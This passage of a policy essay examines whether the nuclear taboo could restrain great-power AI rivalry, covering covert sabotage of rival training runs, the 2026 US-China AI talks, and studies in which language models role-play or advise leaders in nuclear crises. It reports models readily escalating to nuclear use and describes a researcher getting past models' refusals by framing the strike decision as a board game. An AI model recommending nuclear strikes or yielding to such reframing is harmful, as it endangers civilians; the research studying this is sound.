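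The 42 percent includes delays that cyberattacks alone could cause, so it is not an estimate of preventive war. Patell and Guest report that researchers differ dramatically on the likelihood of war, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low one. The historical record favours the low estimates, since great powers have repeatedly let rivals acquire nuclear weapons without attacking them. But those weapons only reduced the great powers' freedom of action. They didn't threaten to remove all means of retaliation, as AI might, so the record may understate the temptation to attack a rival over AI.

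### Which attacks the taboos cover

The taboos would restrain some of these attacks much more than others.

| Attack on a rival's AI project | Does a taboo cover it? | What else discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing plans or models | No | Very little |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | No | The risk of discovery |
| Openly disabling a power supply by cyberattack | Hardly, unless many civilians die | Retaliation in kind |
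| Hiring criminals to blow up a data centre | Only if others trace it to the government | Retaliation, if they trace it |
| Firing missiles at a data centre | Yes, as an open attack on a great power | Escalation to nuclear war |
| Exploding a nuclear weapon high above the country to destroy electronics | Yes, as nuclear use | Nuclear retaliation |

Delaney says that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but that a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project is far outside accepted conduct. The Stuxnet worm supports his claim about cyberattacks. It physically damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010 and caused much less outcry than bombs would have.

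The taboos may therefore push competition towards covert sabotage. This is a benefit, because ruining a training run kills nobody, but no good firebreak separates covert sabotage from open war. A cyberattack on a power station can kill hospital patients, and a government whose data centre is destroyed in an unexplained explosion has to guess who caused it. The old rule on submarines failed partly because commanders had to make a similar judgement through a periscope. A missile landing on someone's territory is at least as easy to recognise as a nuclear explosion, so the clearest place to stop is probably just before the use of open military force.

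The nuclear explosion in the last row might kill few people directly, so a government could present it as a limited exception to the taboo.

The taboos do even less to protect the state that is behind in AI from what it fears most, being disarmed by its rival. The leading state might disable the other's missiles with cyberattacks and swarms of drones, without a nuclear explosion and perhaps with few deaths. The nuclear taboo does not prohibit this, so a Chinese leader who was certain that the United States would never use a nuclear weapon first could still have reason to attack.

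### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not destroy its rivals even if AI made this easy. They do not propose that it give up its lead. They argue that reassuring rivals is in the country's own interest, because it would suffer terribly in a preventive war even if it won.

A state's promise of restraint over AI may fail for two reasons. First, a shift in power changes the state's incentives. A state may keep a promise while breaking it would bring serious consequences, but with a decisive advantage it might care little about sanctions or its reputation, and a sum of money that seems enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Second, a government's intentions can change, because voters replace leaders and leaders may want more once they can take it.

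Both difficulties affect each way of making a promise believable.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stake the country's reputation | The president publicly promises to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state can ignore foreign outrage |
| Spend money that cannot be recovered | The government pays for research on making AI follow its stated rules | An aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid an attack until it was ready |
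| Leave a deposit | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them | The deposit may be too small, or the United States may take it back by force |
| Give up the ability | Engineers build weapons that can fire only in answer to an attack | Rivals cannot be sure that no secret system exists |

The second row shows why ordinary goodwill gestures may not work. A gesture is informative when only a well-meaning government would make it. In this case, the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from delaying an attack, so it would give up at least as much as an honest one to make the gesture.

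Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action, and the Pentagon could stop hiding AI weapons programmes from most of the legislators who oversee it. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the stronger measures now. But the example with invented numbers shows why the weaker ones could still help. A little reassurance from the leading state is enough while the trailing state doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, but once those doubts have gone, almost no amount may be enough.

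A taboo on destroying another great power would avoid the difficulty about incentives, since a leader who truly observed it would not weigh the consequences of breaking it, but the difficulty about intentions would remain. Other people's disgust largely restrained Eisenhower and Nixon, and a decisive advantage would make allies and world opinion matter much less. Voters could still restrain a president, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish one for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

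### When there may be no next round

Rivals' restraint also depends on whether they expect to deal with each other again. A government that cheats can expect sanctions, lost trade or a broken agreement later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues that rapid progress would weaken this restraint, because a state that got far enough ahead might never have to face its rivals as equals again. The state that is behind can see this too, and may decide it has no better option than to fight while it still can.

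Restraint is sensitive to the chance that rivals will still be able to punish cheating in the future. Suppose that good relations are worth 10 points a year to a government, and that *d* is the chance each year that its rivals will still be able to punish it the next year. By cheating, the government would give up future benefits worth 10 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + ...), which equals 10 × *d*/(1 − *d*).

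| Chance that rivals can still punish next year | Value of continued good relations | If cheating gains 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 190 | Keep the agreement |
| 91 percent | 101 | Barely keep it |
| 70 percent | 23 | Cheat |

The gain from cheating is the same in every row. A government could abandon an agreement merely because it has begun to doubt that the present balance will last, even if AI has not yet given anyone a new weapon.

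Cotton-Barratt adds that fast progress gives states more to hide. A government might overestimate a rival's secret project, or start a war because it misunderstood a technology only a few months old. He thinks moral aversion to starting a nuclear war may help when leaders are confused or under stress, but is too weak to rely on. He would prefer governments to agree early about how to share power as well as wealth, so that each always has a better option than war. The proposal is attractive, but it depends on the parties being able to enforce the agreement later.

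### What war would do to limits on AI

If the United States and China went to war, each would soon stop assuming that the other would hold back. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Many data centres would also become lawful targets under the 1977 treaty, because a data centre used to help plan air strikes would probably count as contributing to military action.

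Governments would probably take more risks with AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept at least a ten percent chance of losing control of an AI system rather than let a rival win. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Limits sometimes survive a total war, as the limit on gas did in Europe, but armies did not rely on gas. Military AI is already closer to the bomber of 1939, which air forces relied on. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A military that depends on AI will not readily give it up while it is losing a war.

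A war over Taiwan could nevertheless slow AI development, because the island is central to the production of advanced chips. It might remove the limits on AI development and much of the hardware at the same time. The United States and China have few such limits now, so the greater loss would be the chance to negotiate them.

### When rivals accept limits on weapons

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined what successful limits on weapons have had in common. States have to want the limit, which depends on whether the weapon seems more horrible than useful. They must also be able to make it work, which is easier when the line is clear, armed forces can obey it in practice, each side can check that the other is complying, and few countries have to agree.

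Complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because armies can still use lasers that dazzle the enemy temporarily. More complicated rules have worked between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those covered building and deploying weapons in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. States have broken treaties and kept informal understandings, including some unwritten ones.

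By these standards, a general limit on AI looks unpromising. Governments expect AI to be extremely useful, and no use of it has yet been horrible enough to outweigh this. "No AI" is also much less clear than "no gas", since AI includes software that predicts when a truck will need repairs. A system's owners could also change its software within hours of an inspection. Scharre and Lamberth think states could still agree to limit particular military uses, and suggest regulating things outsiders can observe, such as the size of a drone or the computing facilities behind a system.

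A limit on building the most powerful AI systems would need far fewer parties than a ban on military AI. The United States and China could achieve a great deal by themselves. Compliance might also be easier to check, because the most advanced training takes place in large buildings full of scarce chips. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. Patell and Guest are more cautious because a rival would also need to know what was happening inside the buildings, and they describe the technology for this as immature.

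### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, mainly about accidents and misunderstandings. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations by 21 September. Later that week President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

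The United States and China use different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements. The Chinese statement calls it an "AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange will be "in November 2026", while the American one says "by November 2026". The two statements otherwise describe almost the same arrangement.

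On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen the following week. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

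After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. He insisted that the competition for AI supremacy did not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi made a similar but broader remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate meeting for the exchange due by November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

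The incident channel could be useful even if the leaders agree on nothing else. Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, which could hide sabotage but could also make an accidental failure look like sabotage. Officials might be able to clear this up by phone if they believe what the other side tells them.

Nothing announced so far limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, or deals with what the country in the lead might do to the other. Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents' personal warmth is also weak reassurance. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, so his remark illustrates Patell and Guest's worry that intentions change with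 the people who hold them.

### Whether deterrence is enough

Restraint over AI may not need a taboo. A government whose own cities are vulnerable has enough reason not to fire missiles at another nuclear power's data centres. Scharre and Lamberth write that fear of the enemy's reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armed forces in the heat of war. Self-interest could restrain even a state that no longer feared retaliation. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win without heavy losses, and suggests that a dominant United States might prefer to grow rich and trade with China than to accept the losses involved in overthrowing its government.

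This view is hard to fault for open attacks between the United States and China today, because deterrence predicts the restraint and none of the evidence about AI requires another explanation. It is too strong as a general account, because the United States did not use poison gas against Japan in 1945 and ruled out nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1990, even though it had little retaliation to fear. Scharre and Lamberth themselves accept that a state's own sense of what is appropriate can hold it back. Delaney also thinks Chinese leaders might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin attacks that seemed strategically sound, which is close to how a taboo would work.

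Deterrence also helps least in the case governments fear most, in which AI allows one state to disarm another. Self-interest would then protect the weaker state only while the attacker stood to lose a lot by conquering it. The surveys and crises of the nuclear age provide little evidence about whether people would find such an attack repugnant, because an attack that disarmed a country and killed few people would involve no mushroom cloud, fallout or burned cities.

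## Whether AI systems that advise leaders would keep the taboo

The nuclear taboo has always depended on people's attitudes to nuclear weapons. Truman held back because he was horrified by them, and Nixon because other people were. Some proposals never reached a president because an official lower down thought them out of the question. An AI system that drew up a president's options might list a nuclear strike alongside the others, with an estimate of its chance of success. Polls and archives can't show whether it would do this, because they record what people think or thought.

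Software that doesn't share that horror could still predict public outrage correctly and advise against a strike because of it. In the earlier inequality, it would need realistic values for *M*, the moral and political damage from nuclear use, and *V*, the value of the unbroken record. A system that estimates only military results leaves both out. Even a system that included them would still be weighing whether to strike, and a strict taboo rules out weighing it at all.

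### How machine advice could weaken restraint

AI systems already help plan military operations. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites press reports that American forces used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and plan strikes during their 2026 campaign in Iran. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect governments to start consulting such systems soon about whether to go to war. Much of the research in the collection they introduce warns that this could make states less restrained.

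People tend to accept a computer's output, a habit known as automation bias. Language models may make this habit worse because they seem to deliberate, although they are predicting which word is likely to come next. A president who mistakes a model's prediction for a considered judgment may also feel less responsible for a war that follows.

Governments may also become worse at learning from their mistakes. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq could trace how ministers decided to invade, and concluded that war had not been a last resort. If a government goes to war mainly because of a model's forecast, a later inquiry might find the forecast but no usable account of how the model produced it. A government that cannot work out why it broke a norm will find it harder to change its procedures, and foreign criticism may have less effect on it.

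Rivals could also misread each other. Deterrence depends on the other side feeling fear and understanding signals, but an automated underwater vehicle might not recognise a warning shot.

These arguments are plausible but, as Erskine and Miller acknowledge, still mostly predictions. The argument about learning from mistakes also overstates how well governments learn now. Leaders already hide their reasons for war, and Britain's Iraq inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion. An inquiry might get better evidence from an AI system's stored forecast than from a minister's memory.

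The philosopher Karina Vold is more optimistic. In Erskine and Miller's summary, she argues that AI could help commanders compare courses of action and picture their results, and could offset human weaknesses such as exhaustion and strong emotion. Her argument can be taken further. Engineers could build a system that refuses to plan a nuclear first strike, or that must report the likely civilian deaths and foreign reaction before it recommends anything. Such a system would not lose office after a defeat, so it would have no personal reason to gamble on a nuclear strike to avoid one.

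But a government can choose a different system. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with military contractors, and made a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. Developers have also relaxed their own limits. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, although it kept a ban on developing weapons, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. None of these limits concerned nuclear use specifically, but if engineers built the nuclear taboo into a military system, it would last only as long as the government wanted it there.

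### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what current models do when nobody has built in such a limit. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

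The countries were invented, but they resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta had a larger army and 347 warheads. The instructions gave each leader a personality. Beta's leader was cunning, unpredictable and willing to take risks.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through protests, conventional war and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for his analysis, with 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions in words.

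He added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew the change was unintended. Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
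|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86 percent | 79 percent | 64 percent |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64 percent | 29 percent | 36 percent |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | 7 percent | 14 percent |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, the opponent de-escalated only 18 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing.

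Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other two models. Without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. Both of its all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one, it had chosen several small nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full exchange. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text is clear that it didn't. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn.

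Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to the models. They described nuclear weapons as tools and never expressed horror at them. GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to spare cities, as someone who observes the norm against killing civilians would. It was not observing a nuclear taboo, which would also have ruled out small nuclear strikes on soldiers.

Payne suggests two explanations. The models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or the human taboo may look stronger than it is because no great-power crisis has yet pushed leaders hard enough to break it.

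### What the games can and cannot show

The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation gained territory. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but the scoring had no penalty for killing civilians, angering allies or ending the record of non-use. Every game also had a winner, including the two that ended at the deadline with a decisive nuclear strike, whereas both sides might lose a real nuclear war.

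In effect, Payne tested whether the models would observe a taboo when the rules gave them no reason to, and mostly they didn't. This matters because a military might well build a planning tool that scores options much as Payne's game did. But people trying to win a board game might not observe the taboo either, and Payne had no human players for comparison. American officials resisted nuclear use in the Cold War wargames that Reid Pauly studied, but those games were different from Payne's.

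The 95 percent figure may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic strike (850) above using tactical weapons (450), and he seems to count everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. In one game, Claude chose the strategic threat partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Some of the 20 games may therefore have included an extreme threat but no nuclear explosion.

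The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because Payne built them into particular scenarios, such as one about a regime's survival, and cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. With so few games, one or two different results would change the percentages a good deal. The models were also playing leaders, not advising them, and their developers have since replaced all three.

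### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to advise real countries. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

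In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. But the models chose nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues call the low rate of nuclear use consistent with the taboo, but warn that advice that offers nuclear threats so readily could help make them normal. George H. W. Bush's government similarly distinguished between threatening and using nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991.

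Repetition explains part of the difference from Payne's results. His average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47 percent, which is half of Payne's figure. Much of the rest probably comes from his scoring and from the models being able to see that they were losing.

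The answers in the benchmark were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by four to eight percentage points for three models, including GPT-5.2.

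Jensen and colleagues, like Payne, had no human answers for comparison. They also gave the models only one decision at a time, so earlier decisions had no effect on later ones. They cite a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did compare models with national-security experts, in a game about a war between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

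### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came closer than either of those studies to the desert bunker case, in which the enemy cannot retaliate. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons, and its rival had none. Launching would destroy the rival and win the game with no risk. The instructions did not mention morality or civilians, and they said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

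Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, in three situations. Alpha was losing badly, level with its rival, or so far ahead that it would win anyway.

| Launches in English, then in Japanese | Alpha is losing | Level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
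| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The language a model reasoned in seemed to matter most. In a further test in which Alpha was already winning, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to write its analysis in. The model launched 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often brought up civilian deaths, although almost none of the thousands of answers in the study mentioned Hiroshima. Touchent suggests that the models absorbed an attitude to nuclear weapons from Japanese writing. If so, a model can acquire a community's taboo from its language without having any memories of its own.

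Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so its choice of words may have caused some of the effect, although Gemini showed the effect too. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so a small change of wording could matter as much as a change of language. Touchent says that the taboo seems absent in English, but Claude Opus never launched in English unless Alpha was losing. And because a launch wiped out the rival country, a model that held back may have been avoiding mass killing rather than nuclear weapons as such.

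Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Refusing even to discuss a strike is the closest any of these models came to a strict taboo. To get answers, Touchent had to present the decision as a board game, and that was enough.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, escalated to nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games, and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs. Its recommendations depended on what the task rewarded. People's survey answers also depend heavily on the scenario, but a range this wide suggests that the model had no settled aversion to nuclear weapons.

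### Human control of nuclear use

Governments have mostly answered this problem by promising to leave the decisions to people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said so in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.

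The pledge requires little sacrifice at present. Erskine and Miller find hardly any interest anywhere in letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, although some analysts have argued that automatic retaliation would strengthen deterrence. A pledge that requires little at first can still become a stronger restraint, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did.

Soldiers could usually tell when someone had broken the gas ban, but nobody outside a government can see how much a president relied on a machine. A president who approves whatever the system recommends has kept the promise, even if nobody in the room understands the recommendation. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect that several may develop their own AI systems, which could give conflicting advice in a crisis. That might at least force the president to think. A single confident recommendation could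 be more dangerous, since the same model might have produced a different one if an official had run it again.

Governments have also never had to give up much to keep the promise. If a government believed that an enemy could destroy its leaders and communications within minutes, it would find automatic retaliation much more attractive. The rule on submarines had broad support too, until keeping it put navies at a serious disadvantage.

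### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have had less success with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Talks in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have gone on for more than a decade without a binding rule. A new round opened in March 2026 with 128 states. Its mandate ran until September, and a review conference in November was to decide what to do with the draft text. In 2023, Russia told the UN that human control was a priority for many delegations, but that its own priorities were "somewhat different".

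A separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI has lost support. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States was one of 61 states that supported the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. Hiebert wants the middle powers to maintain a code of conduct until the great powers see its value. In the 1950s, non-nuclear states similarly kept condemning the bomb at the UN against American wishes.

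Nearly all of these efforts deal with weapons on the battlefield. Erskine and Miller point out that rules on AI advice about whether to start a war have rarely come up in negotiations. The Seoul document is a partial exception because it calls for human control over the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as those that carry it out.

None of this amounts to a taboo yet. Human control of nuclear use is closer to becoming one, because no government openly defends giving it up. Limits on autonomous weapons are still only declarations, and the states with the strongest armed forces have stopped signing them. Legro found that what armed services had prepared to do predicted their conduct in the Second World War better than the rules their governments had accepted. Hiebert cites an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which found prototypes of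 systems that identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 sets out plans to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". If Legro's finding still applies, limits on autonomous weapons are likely to be abandoned early in a major war. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches should last longer, because no armed service is publicly known to be preparing to break it.
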